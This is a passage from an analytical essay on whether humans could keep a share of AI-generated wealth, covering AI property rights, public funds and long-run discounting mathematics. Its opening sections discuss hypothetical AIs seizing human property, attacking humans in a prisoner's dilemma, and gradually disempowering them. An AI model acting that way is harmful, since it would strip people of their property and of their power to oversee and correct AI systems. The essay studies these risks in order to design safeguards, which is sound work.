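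Filan also pointed out that people kill pigs, although pigs plainly want to live. Assadi answered that humans, unlike animals, can understand an offer and keep an agreement, and compared humans to someone selling ice cream on a beach, whom Amazon doesn't rob despite being vastly more sophisticated. But Amazon leaves the seller alone because a state stronger than either of them would punish theft, and whether such a state would still protect humans is what's in dispute.

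A rough calculation shows how much fear the argument needs. Suppose humans own a share s of all wealth, and AIs own the rest and discount the future at a rate r. Each year the AIs have a chance λ of losing their property. If taking everything from humans costs nothing else, it still leaves the AIs worse off when it raises λ by more than

s/(1 − s) × (r + λ).

If r is 5% and λ is 0.1%, the threshold is about 0.6 percentage points a year when humans own a tenth of all wealth, and 0.05 points when they own a hundredth. So a slight loss of trust would be enough to protect humans who owned little.

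But a seizure may cause no such loss of trust. Other people's property did not become worthless after Henry VIII and the French revolutionaries took the Church's land. English landowners could assume their own land was safe because they weren't monks. This is the weakest point in Assadi's case, because AIs could just as easily assume that a seizure of human property wouldn't threaten their own.

Even if the argument holds, it gives more reason to expect that property will be safe than that promises will be kept. An AI that would not dare take someone's shares might still be willing to vote to cut a dividend or a basic income. The American government has cut tax rates, benefits and subsidies many times without leading people to conclude that property rights had collapsed.

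### A bargain while humans still own things

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related argument that covers taxes and basic income as well as shares. Humans will enter the age of AGI owning nearly everything, including chips, factories and power contracts. An AI company could build its own civilisation in the desert, but it would grow faster by leasing what it needs from people. Companies that accept human laws should therefore outcompete those that don't, as long as the laws aren't too burdensome.

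Patel compares the result to the way workers support retired people. Patel estimates that Americans who earn six figures give roughly a fifth of their income to the old. They pay because complying is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating, though they might leave if the rate were 99%. AIs could support humans for the same reason, without particular love for them.

One reader objected that it is hard to find any group that lost all its economic power and kept its political power. One weakness of the comparison with pensioners is that AIs can't expect to become human one day. The leverage Patel describes also fades once AIs can build their own factories, because they no longer need to lease ours. Humans are then in the same position as the World Bank in Chad once the oil flowed.

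In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that under current law, humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then gets 1 more by attacking, whether or not the other attacks.

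Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. Humans and AIs could then trade, starting with small deals, and an attack would end the trade. In the example, if future trade is worth more than 1 to each side, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Each side still does better by attacking a partner that is about to attack, so the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. Salib said in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) that the present system, in which AIs are their makers' property, probably makes a catastrophe more likely.

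This depends on humans having something to sell. In an online discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs would soon own everything. A co-author replied that much would depend on whether people kept at least a relative advantage in producing some goods. Assadi's version avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that AIs want to hire people, but it relies more on the AIs' fear of one another.

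AI property rights would also reduce what the public has to share. If AIs keep their wages, the companies that built them earn less, and so does any fund that holds the companies' shares. Assadi suggests that companies could train AIs to pay back their wages willingly, or keep a stake in what each AI earns. With a 10% stake, a public fund that owned 5% of the company would have a claim on 0.5% of its AIs' earnings. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that property and contract rights for AIs would improve economic outcomes, which might make up for some of the lost income. But the AIs' earnings would have to be ten times as high to make up for the smaller stake. Filan also wondered why anyone would pay to build AIs that could keep their wages.

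### Keeping the property and losing ground

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that humans could keep all their property and still become unimportant. It compares them to Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within one or two centuries the aristocracy had become a minor force, in some countries without any violence.

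Part of the explanation is that capital changed form. Land had been the main source of wealth, but then factories and railways grew much faster. The aristocrats could in theory have bought a piece of everything, but most of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily invest in. The same is true of start-ups today. Owners of old capital also can't charge each newcomer the most it could afford, because they don't know how profitable a new business will be. Newcomers therefore keep some of the gains and reinvest them, which compounds the old owners' loss. Managers, too, know far more about a company than its shareholders do and can usually get their way. According to the essay, this last problem will probably be much worse when the managers are AIs.

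The leak of new wealth to newcomers matters more for the original owners' power than for their income. Suppose that each time total wealth doubles, existing owners capture half of the new wealth and newcomers get the rest. The original owners' share falls by a quarter with each doubling, so after ten doublings they own about 6% of all wealth. They are still about 58 times richer than when they started, because total wealth has grown about a thousandfold. If existing owners captured 99% of the new wealth each time, the original owners would still hold about 95% of all wealth after ten doublings.

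*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* accepts that people might live extremely well even as their share shrank. That could satisfy someone who only needs a replacement for wages. The danger is that a tiny share gives people little protection, and that AIs could outbid them for things that stay scarce, such as energy and land.

Readers disagreed about the aristocrats. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and another replied that this counts only the families that survived, leaving out the French court and the Qing dynasty. More seriously, a reader objected that the whole argument changes if AIs reliably serve their owners. An aristocrat with perfectly loyal factory managers would have had much less to fear from the Industrial Revolution. A public fund would need AIs that are loyal to its beneficiaries, and a company that trains its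 AIs to obey its own managers does not give the public that protection.

A fund that holds shares only in today's leading companies could miss the largest AI company of 2126, which may not exist yet. A 5% stake in Anthropic, for example, would not give the fund a share of a new company. A tax on all capital would cover new companies automatically, as would a law requiring every large AI company to issue shares to the public.

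## What a distant promise is worth when discount rates are uncertain

Whoever controls a public fund has to choose between paying people now and investing for people who may not be born for a century. Economists compare the two using a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce a benefit's value for each year it is delayed. Nobody knows the right rate for the next two centuries.

### What goes into a discount rate

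For a benefit-sharing promise, the discount rate has three parts:

d = δ + ηy + λ.

Pure time preference, δ, is the discount applied to a benefit simply because it comes later. The middle part reflects the fact that an extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer, where y is the yearly growth in the recipients' income and η measures how quickly the dollar's worth falls as income rises. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The last part, λ, is the hazard rate.

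A promise to pay $1,000 in 200 years is worth 91 cents today if δ is 1%, income growth is 2%, η is 1 and the hazard rate λ is 0.5%, which gives a total discount rate of 3.5%. Trustees who care equally about every generation would set δ to zero, which raises the value to $6.74. They can't set λ to zero on the same grounds, because it is a fact about the promise rather than a judgement about whose welfare counts.

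The middle part can also be negative. If AI replaced the recipients' work and their income fell by 1% a year, the original rate of 3.5% would drop to 0.5%, and the promise would be worth $368. Most discussions of discounting assume that future people will be richer, but someone worried about losing wages to AI doubts that assumption.

Market interest rates already include some of these parts. The yield on a risky government's bonds, for example, compensates investors for expected defaults, so adding λ to it would count the same risk twice.

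Freeman, Groom and Nesje (2016) asked more than 200 experts about the long-term discount rate for public projects and its components. The median answer was 2%, and over 90% found a rate between 1% and 3% acceptable. Only a minority gave answers that fitted the standard formula (the one above without λ). Present values still vary widely between 1% and 3%, since $1,000 in 200 years is worth $135 today at the lower rate and $2.48 at the higher.

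### Why the lowest rate comes to dominate

When the discount rate is uncertain, we should average the possible discount factors, where a discount factor is what a future dollar is worth today. The economist Martin Weitzman (1998) showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that the more obvious method, averaging the rates themselves, is a mistake.

*Discounting the distant future* (Newell and Pizer, 2003) gives an example. A project will pay $1,000 in 200 years, and the right discount rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal probability. At the average rate of 4%, the payment is worth 34 cents today. But it is worth $135 at 1% and almost nothing at 7%, so its expected value is $68, about 200 times its value at the average rate.

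For the general case, let scenario j have probability pⱼ and a constant rate rⱼ. The expected discount factor after t years is

A(t) = Σ pⱼ exp(−rⱼt).

The rate at which A(t) is shrinking in year t is

R(t) = −A′(t)/A(t) = Σ wⱼ(t)rⱼ, where wⱼ(t) = pⱼ exp(−rⱼt)/A(t).

R(t) is therefore a weighted average of the possible rates, but the weights change over time. Compare any scenario j with scenario 1, which has the lowest rate:

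wⱼ/w₁ = (pⱼ/p₁) exp(−(rⱼ − r₁)t).

This ratio falls towards zero as t grows. Compounding at a high rate makes a scenario's payments so small that they stop affecting the average, and R(t) approaches the lowest rate. Weitzman also showed how fast it gets there:

R′(t) = −Σ wⱼ(rⱼ − R)².

The right-hand side is minus the weighted variance of the rates. The more the possible rates differ, the faster the effective rate falls.

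R(t) applies to a single year in the future. The certainty-equivalent discount rate for the whole period, −ln A(t)/t, falls more slowly because it includes the early years. In the example, it is 1.35% over 200 years, while R(t) in the 200th year is 1.00%.

Under Weitzman's result, the distant future still counts for less than the present. If the rate is known to be 4% for the next fifty years and is uncertain after that, every payment beyond year 50 still loses 86% of its value over those fifty years. The lower rates only affect how payments in the far future compare with one another.

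### When the hazard is uncertain

At a constant hazard rate λ, the chance that a promise survives t years is exp(−λt). This has the same form as a discount factor, so the same result applies to hazard rates. A new fund might have a sound design, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, or a fragile one, with a hazard of 2%. If the two are equally likely, the average hazard is 1.05%.

| Years | Chance of survival, averaged over both designs | Chance of survival at the average hazard | Certainty-equivalent hazard | Hazard for funds that have lasted this long |
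|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66% | 59% | 0.83% | 0.63% |
| 100 | 52% | 35% | 0.65% | 0.35% |
| 200 | 42% | 12% | 0.44% | 0.14% |
| 500 | 30% | 0.5% | 0.24% | 0.10% |

After 200 years, the correct chance of survival is more than three times the chance calculated from the average hazard. At 50 years the difference is small, which supports the advice in Pannell Discussions' *Weitzman discounting* (2019) to use the method for projects that last a century or more.

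The last column falls even though no individual fund becomes safer. If founders set up 500 sound funds and 500 fragile ones, about 452 sound funds and 68 fragile ones are left after a century. Fragile funds were half of the original group but are only 13% of the survivors, so the survivors as a group fail less often. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that institutions become stronger with age.

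Mixing strong and weak institutions always pushes a group's hazard down over time, because the weak ones tend to fail first. A constant hazard, as in Harper's civilisations, may therefore mean that the individual members were getting weaker. If the hazard rises, as it did for premodern states in their first two centuries, the typical member must have been weakening even faster than the data show.

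A fund's survival is also evidence that its design is sound, but this evidence builds slowly. After ten years without failing, the chance that a fund is sound has risen only from 50% to 55%. After a century it is 87%. The public will therefore learn little about how durable today's AI promises are from whether companies keep them for the next decade.

Two possible hazards are a crude description of what anyone believes. A common alternative is the gamma distribution, a flexible curve that covers every rate above zero. If its mean is μ and its standard deviation is σ, then

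E[exp(−λt)] = (1 + tσ²/μ)^(−μ²/σ²).

With μ and σ both at 1%, the chance of surviving 200 years is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, compared with 14% for a hazard known to be 1%. At 500 years, the chances are 17% and 0.7%.

Some of that optimism comes from the shape of the curve, which gives a 10% chance that the hazard is below 0.1% a year. But a fund can't be safer than the society around it. If wars and collapses add an unavoidable 0.1% a year to the hazard, the 200-year figure drops from 33% to 27% and the 500-year figure from 17% to 10%.

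The probability of a sound design matters more than the exact curve. In the two-design example, if only one fund in ten is sound, the chance of surviving 200 years falls from 42% to 10%. If the annual rate is equally likely to be the historical starting point of 0.5% or the pessimistic 2%, the chance is 19%. Uncertainty raises the estimate in each case, but it can't make a promise that is probably fragile likely to last.

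### How much the experts disagree

*Gamma Discounting (Weitzman, 2001)* reports what real interest rate 2,160 economists from 48 countries would use for projects to limit climate change. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a mean of just under 4% and a standard deviation of just under 3%. The answers roughly followed a gamma distribution, so the effective rate for a single year starts near 4% and falls to about 1.2% after a century and 0.7% after two. At these rates, a dollar in 200 years is worth about 4.7 cents today, or 130 times its value at a constant rate equal to the mean.

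Whether this calculation makes sense depends on why the economists disagreed. If they had different ethical views, evidence would not settle the matter, and the spread in their answers would be a fair measure of disagreement. But if they were all trying to forecast the same thing, the average of 2,160 forecasts could be much more accurate than any single one. The uncertainty would then be smaller than the spread, and the effective rate would decline slowly or hardly at all.

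Hazard estimates raise the same problem. Trammell's 0.5% and the critic's 2% differ partly because they count different things as failure. Averaging over them makes sense for someone who doesn't know how well a fund will resist drift, but it can't settle whether drift should count as failure.

### How long high and low rates last

Weitzman's result also depends on the uncertainty persisting. If a new coin toss set the rate every year in the 1% or 7% example, the high and low years would nearly cancel out. The $1,000 would then be worth 37 cents instead of $68, and 37 cents is barely more than its value at a constant 4%.

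Newell and Pizer used two centuries of American interest rates to estimate how long deviations from the long-run average last. In their model, some share of each year's deviation carries over into the next year. The rate eventually drifts back to the average unless the whole deviation carries over, in which case it follows a random walk and has no tendency to return to any level. Their best estimate of the share was 98%, which means a deviation takes about 34 years to halve, but the data couldn't rule out a random walk.

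| | Random walk | Rates that return to an average |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rate today | 4% | 4% |
| Effective rate after 200 years | 1% | above 3% |
| Increase in the value of a payment 400 years away | more than 40,000 times | 130 times |
| Increase in the value of limiting climate change | almost double | 14% |

Newell and Pizer preferred the random walk because they thought interest rates in the distant past reveal little about the future. Longer records suggest otherwise. Schmelzing (2020), in *Eight centuries of global real interest rates, R-G, and the ‘suprasecular’ decline*, reconstructed real rates back to the early fourteenth century for countries that made up 78% of the advanced economies' output. He found that they fell by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points a century.

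Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022), in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022*, then tested how rates move around that declining trend. Deviations from the trend typically halved within one to three years, which is much too fast for a random walk. They found few lasting breaks in the trend. The clearest came around the Black Death and in 1557, when several large governments defaulted.

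The longer record is better evidence on persistence because a test on a short sample often can't distinguish rates that revert slowly from rates that don't revert at all. It weakens Newell and Pizer's argument for a rapidly falling effective rate. But it also shows that rates have been falling for seven centuries, which is a different reason to use low rates for the distant future. The main uncertainty is then whether the decline will continue.

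A fund's hazard could persist longer than an interest rate, because its legal form and its power to refuse demands may stay the same for generations, but politics changes more often. If the fund's annual hazard were reset at random to 0.1% or 2% every twenty years as politics changed, its chance of lasting 200 years would be 15%. This is much closer to the 12% chance at the average hazard than to the 42% chance if the hazard were chosen once and never changed. A founder therefore has reason to be optimistic about the long run only if the fund's safety comes from something that outlasts governments.

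### What people pay for the distant future

House prices give some direct evidence on how buyers value benefits a century away. In Britain and Singapore, people can buy a home as a freehold, which lasts forever, or as a leasehold, which typically lasts between 99 and 999 years. A freehold costs more than a 100-year leasehold on the same home because its buyer also owns the home after year 100.

Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, compared sale prices of similar homes. Leaseholds with 100 years left sold for 10% to 15% less than freeholds, and those with 125 to 150 years left for 5% to 8% less. Leaseholds with more than 700 years left cost the same as freeholds. If buyers discount rents at a constant rate r and expect them to grow at q, the price gap for a lease of T years is

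exp(−(r − q)T).

A gap of 10% to 15% at 100 years implies that r − q is between 1.9% and 2.3%. Giglio and colleagues add expected rent growth to this and put the discount rate for claims beyond a century below 2.6%. That is surprisingly low given that housing has returned an average of 7% to 9% a year. Even at a return of 6.5% and rent growth of 2%, rents after year 100 should make up only about 1% of a home's price.

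The gap also reflects the perceived risk of losing the property. A buyer who expected the state to seize freeholds would pay less for the distant years, so the discount rate of 1.9% to 2.3% has to cover that risk as well as every other reason for discounting. A constant hazard of 2% a year would account for all or nearly all of it. British and Singaporean buyers therefore apparently expect property rights to last, though they may simply not think about it.

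The evidence has become less secure. Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, repeated the British part of the study with public records. They found the same basic link between lease length and price, but it disappeared when they compared homes in the same building or accounted for the lease's original length. Longer leases may therefore be more common in buildings that are worth more for other reasons.

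Other housing studies still find that discount rates are lower for more distant years. *The Time Value of Housing* (Bracke, 2017) used older British sales to estimate a rate of about 3% at 100 years, after subtracting rent growth. Researchers at the National University of Singapore found low and declining rates in condominium sales from 1995 to 2015. The evidence that rates decline is now stronger than the evidence for any particular rate for 2126. Freeman, Groom and Pizer note that Britain and France already use declining rates to assess public projects.

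### The opposite answer from future values

The French economist Christian Gollier found that an equally natural calculation leads to the opposite conclusion. He converted today's cost into future money instead of converting the future payment into today's money. A dollar invested for 200 years grows to $7.39 at 1% and to about $1.2 million at 7%, for an average of about $600,000. By this method, a project that costs a dollar today should pay at least $600,000 in 200 years, compared with only about $15 by Weitzman's method.

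In general, Gollier's effective rate is

(1/t) ln Σ pᵢ exp(rᵢt),

which rises over time towards the highest possible rate. Both methods look reasonable, and they disagree by a factor of about 40,000.

Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). The calculations above count a dollar as equally valuable in every scenario. But if capital earns 7% for two centuries, people become so rich that another dollar means very little to them. Gollier and Weitzman therefore weighted each scenario by what an extra dollar would be worth to the people in it.

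The algebra is short if η is 1. In their model, people consume the same amount today in every scenario, and their consumption then grows at rᵢ minus their rate of time preference. An extra dollar at time t is therefore worth an amount proportional to exp(−rᵢt). Using this as the weight in Gollier's average gives

Σ pᵢ exp(−rᵢt) exp(rᵢt) / Σ pᵢ exp(−rᵢt) = 1/A(t),

because the two exponentials in the numerator cancel and the probabilities add up to one. This is the future payment that Weitzman's method requires. For other values of η, the weights change both formulas, but the two still agree, and the effective rate still falls towards its lowest possible value.

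High returns on capital might not make the recipients rich. The resolution assumes they do because it uses one typical consumer to represent everyone. If AI companies earn 7% a year while people without shares lose their wages, an extra dollar is still worth a great deal to those people, so Gollier's large future sums deserve more weight than the model gives them.

This puzzle does not arise with hazards. If half of all promises have a 2% chance of lasting 200 years and the other half have an 82% chance, 42% will last, regardless of how anyone values money.

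### Promises that fail in bad times

Weitzman assumed that a project's payoff is unrelated to how well the rest of the world is doing. That assumption rarely holds for long-term promises, because governments tend to seize endowments in hard times, often when the poor most need help.

A hypothetical promise has a 42% chance of paying a dollar. There is a 20% chance of a future crisis, in which a dollar would be worth five times as much to the recipients as in normal times.

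| When the promise pays | Value of the promise |
|---|---|
| Equally often in a crisis and in normal times | $0.76 |
| Never in a crisis | $0.42 |
| Always in a crisis | $1.22 |

The chance of payment is the same in all three rows, but the promise is worth almost three times as much if it pays when people need it.

An AI shareholding could be like the last row. If AI takes over most paid work, AI companies' profits should be high just as wages disappear, so the shares would insure people against losing their jobs. A general portfolio or a home gives less of this protection. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues found in *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates* that real estate tends to lose value when consumption falls, which suggests that the housing rate is too high for an asset that pays off in bad times.

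But a windfall also raises the hazard, so an AI shareholding with weak legal protection could end up in the middle row, even though its profits would have come at the right time.

### The case for patience

If a fund grows at g a year after inflation and faces an annual hazard λ of being lost, each dollar it holds has an expected value of exp((g − λ)t) after t years. Holding the money therefore increases its expected value whenever g is greater than λ. Shares have usually earned more than 2% a year, enough to outweigh a 2% hazard, so by this test almost any fund should hold its money. But the test doesn't account for the possibility that future recipients will need the money less.

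Trammell makes a more careful case for patience. Market interest rates are high partly because most people are impatient, so anyone willing to wait earns extra. A fund that cares equally about all generations collects that payment without sharing the impatience. Suppose the fund earns the market rate, δ + ηy, where δ is now other people's time preference, and the recipients' income grows as fast as everyone else's. The yearly gain from holding, measured by what the money is worth to the recipients, is

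(δ + ηy) − ηy − λ = δ − λ.

Growth cancels out, so holding is worthwhile as long as other people's impatience (δ) exceeds the hazard (λ). If δ is 1% a year and λ is 0.5%, holding a dollar for 200 years makes it worth 2.7 times as much to the people who receive it. If λ is 2% instead, the dollar is worth only 14% as much to them.

Uncertainty about the hazard can reverse the decision about whether to hold the money. At the average hazard of 1.05%, holding it for 200 years loses about 10% of its worth. But if the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, the money's expected worth roughly triples, because the gain at 0.1% is much larger than the loss at 2%.

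Trustees can pay out part of a fund each year instead of all or none of it. If doubling a payout is worth the same whatever its size, the best plan for patient trustees is to pay out a share each year equal to one divided by the fund's expected remaining lifetime. A fund with a known 2% chance of ending each year has an expected lifetime of 50 years, so it should pay out 2%. If that chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, the expected lifetime is 525 years and the share is 0.19%. On a stake worth $74 billion, like Anthropic's, that would be about 40 cents for each American in the first year.

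One good argument against waiting is that recipients may have better investments than the fund does. A poor family that uses a payment to keep a child in school or start a business could earn more on it than the stock market would. Paying such families early then does more for the long term than holding the money, because it keeps growing and nobody can seize it all at once when it is spread among many families.

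A fund can't outgrow the economy forever. One that starts with 0.1% of all wealth and grows three percentage points a year faster than the economy would own all of it after about 230 years. Long before that, its returns would fall or voters would turn against it. The risk to the fund therefore probably rises as it grows, which makes waiting a second century a worse bet than waiting the first.

Defenders of waiting can rightly answer that trustees who hold the money now can still pay it out next year if they learn something new. But whoever controls the fund then will decide how to use that flexibility, and if the trustees have drifted from the original purpose, the public may never benefit from it.

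The case for patience is strongest for a donor who can choose among many causes and doesn't depend on the money. It is much weaker for a fund that replaces wages, because the recipients can't wait for a better year.

### If AI makes growth much faster

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, considered how interest rates would change if investors expected AI to raise world growth above 30% a year. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. With δ at 1% and η at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. Rates would also rise if investors expected AI to kill everyone, because they would then have little reason to save.

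When growth speeds up, the choice between paying now and holding the money depends on whether recipients' incomes keep up and whether the hazard rises. If recipients share in the growth, the higher return and the lower worth of money cancel out, as they did above. The table compares what a dollar held for ten years would be worth to recipients with what a dollar paid now is worth to them.

| Situation | Fund's return | Growth of recipients' income | Hazard | Worth after ten years |
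|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 3% | 2% | 0.5% | $1.05 |
| Fast growth that recipients share | 31% | 30% | 0.5% | $1.05 |
| The same, with a high risk of seizure | 31% | 30% | 20% | $0.15 |
| Fast growth that leaves recipients behind | 31% | 0% | 0.5% | $21 |
| The same, with a high risk of seizure | 31% | 0% | 20% | $3 |

These figures apply only to small payments, because an extra dollar would be worth less to people once the fund had made them rich. They still suggest that people whom growth would leave behind should want their fund to hold its shares until the boom arrives, even at considerable risk. Maresca (2025) models a similar motive among private savers, who accept lower returns from productive capital because wealth is especially valuable when powerful AI arrives. A public fund that sold its AI shares early to pay cash would be selling to people who understood the value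 of holding them until then.

The link between growth and interest rates is uncertain. Chow and colleagues found that in recent decades, higher growth expectations have gone with higher long-term real rates. But Rogoff and colleagues found that over seven centuries, rates mostly moved in the opposite direction from growth. Both findings may hold, because government debt also became safer and easier to trade over that time, which could have lowered rates even while growth pushed them up.

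Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Having more of the same goods makes an extra dollar less useful. But if AI created a treatment that added twenty healthy years to a person's life, people might save heavily to afford it, and interest rates could fall.

Bond yields so far show no sign that investors expect growth of 30%. Ten-year American government bonds yielded 4.85% in late November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026), and part of that only makes up for inflation. A 5% yearly chance that AI would make savings useless, by killing everyone or by ending scarcity, should alone add about five percentage points to the yield.

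News about AI doesn't clearly push rates up either. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, found that US government bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. In their model, this means investors came to expect less growth, or thought an extreme outcome less likely, or both. We can't tell from bond prices whether investors fear extinction or expect unlimited wealth, because money would be useless to them in either case. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also found that yields fell around AI events, but interpreted this as a sign that investors expect AI to improve the government's finances.

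Real borrowing costs reached their highest level in more than a decade in August 2026, according to Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026), while AI companies and governments were both selling more bonds. One analysis, reported in Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026), found that ten-year yields rose by about 0.04 percentage points more on days when large technology companies announced new bonds than on other days. Brooks's *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) blames government deficits instead, because yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. Both explanations concern the demand for loans today, so neither gives much evidence about whether people will be rich in 2040.

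Trustees who expect much faster growth than market prices imply, and fear that the public won't share in it, have a reason to hold AI shares. Those who think extinction is more likely than prices imply should pay out sooner, since extinction would leave nobody to receive the money later.

### Who gets the expected value

The calculations that favour holding rest on averages, and few people would receive anything close to the average. In the row of the last table where recipients are left behind and seizure is likely, a held dollar is worth $3 on average. But the fund has only a 14% chance of lasting the ten years, and if it fails, the recipients get nothing.

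The same is true over longer periods. At a 2% annual hazard, MacAskill's $17,000 has an expected value of $300 after 200 years, which reflects a 1.8% chance of the full $17,000 and a 98.2% chance of nothing. In the example with sound and fragile funds, 98% of the expected value at 200 years comes from the half of the funds that are sound.

Uncertain returns have a similar effect even if nobody breaks the promise. The next table compares two funds that pay nothing out for a century. One holds a single company's shares and the other holds shares from around the world, but both have an expected value that grows at 5% a year. The yearly volatility figures are illustrative.

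| | One company | Worldwide portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of yearly returns | 30% | 15% |
| Expected value of $1 after 100 years | $148 | $148 |
| Median value | $1.65 | $48 |
| Chance of reaching the expected value | 7% | 23% |
| Chance of ending with less than $1 | 43% | 0.5% |

A fund that stays invested in one company's shares has the same expected value as the diversified fund, but its typical result is about a thirtieth as large, because its average depends on a few cases in which the company does extremely well. Selling some of the shares makes the typical result much better, but it reduces the fund's potential gains in those cases and some of its insurance against job losses.

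People who depend on a yearly income therefore need to know how likely the fund is to pay them in any given year and how large a cut they might face. Expected value doesn't measure either of these. For example, two funds might each earn 5% a year, but one pays out 3% of its value every year, while the other pays nothing for fifty years and then starts paying 3%. If both survive, the fund that waited will pay about 4.5 times as much from then on.

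But if the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, each fund has a 34% chance of failing within those fifty years. If the fund that waited fails just before its first payment, the public gets nothing from it. If the other fund fails on the same day, it has already paid out about 2.6 times its starting value, and the public keeps that money even if the rest is seized.
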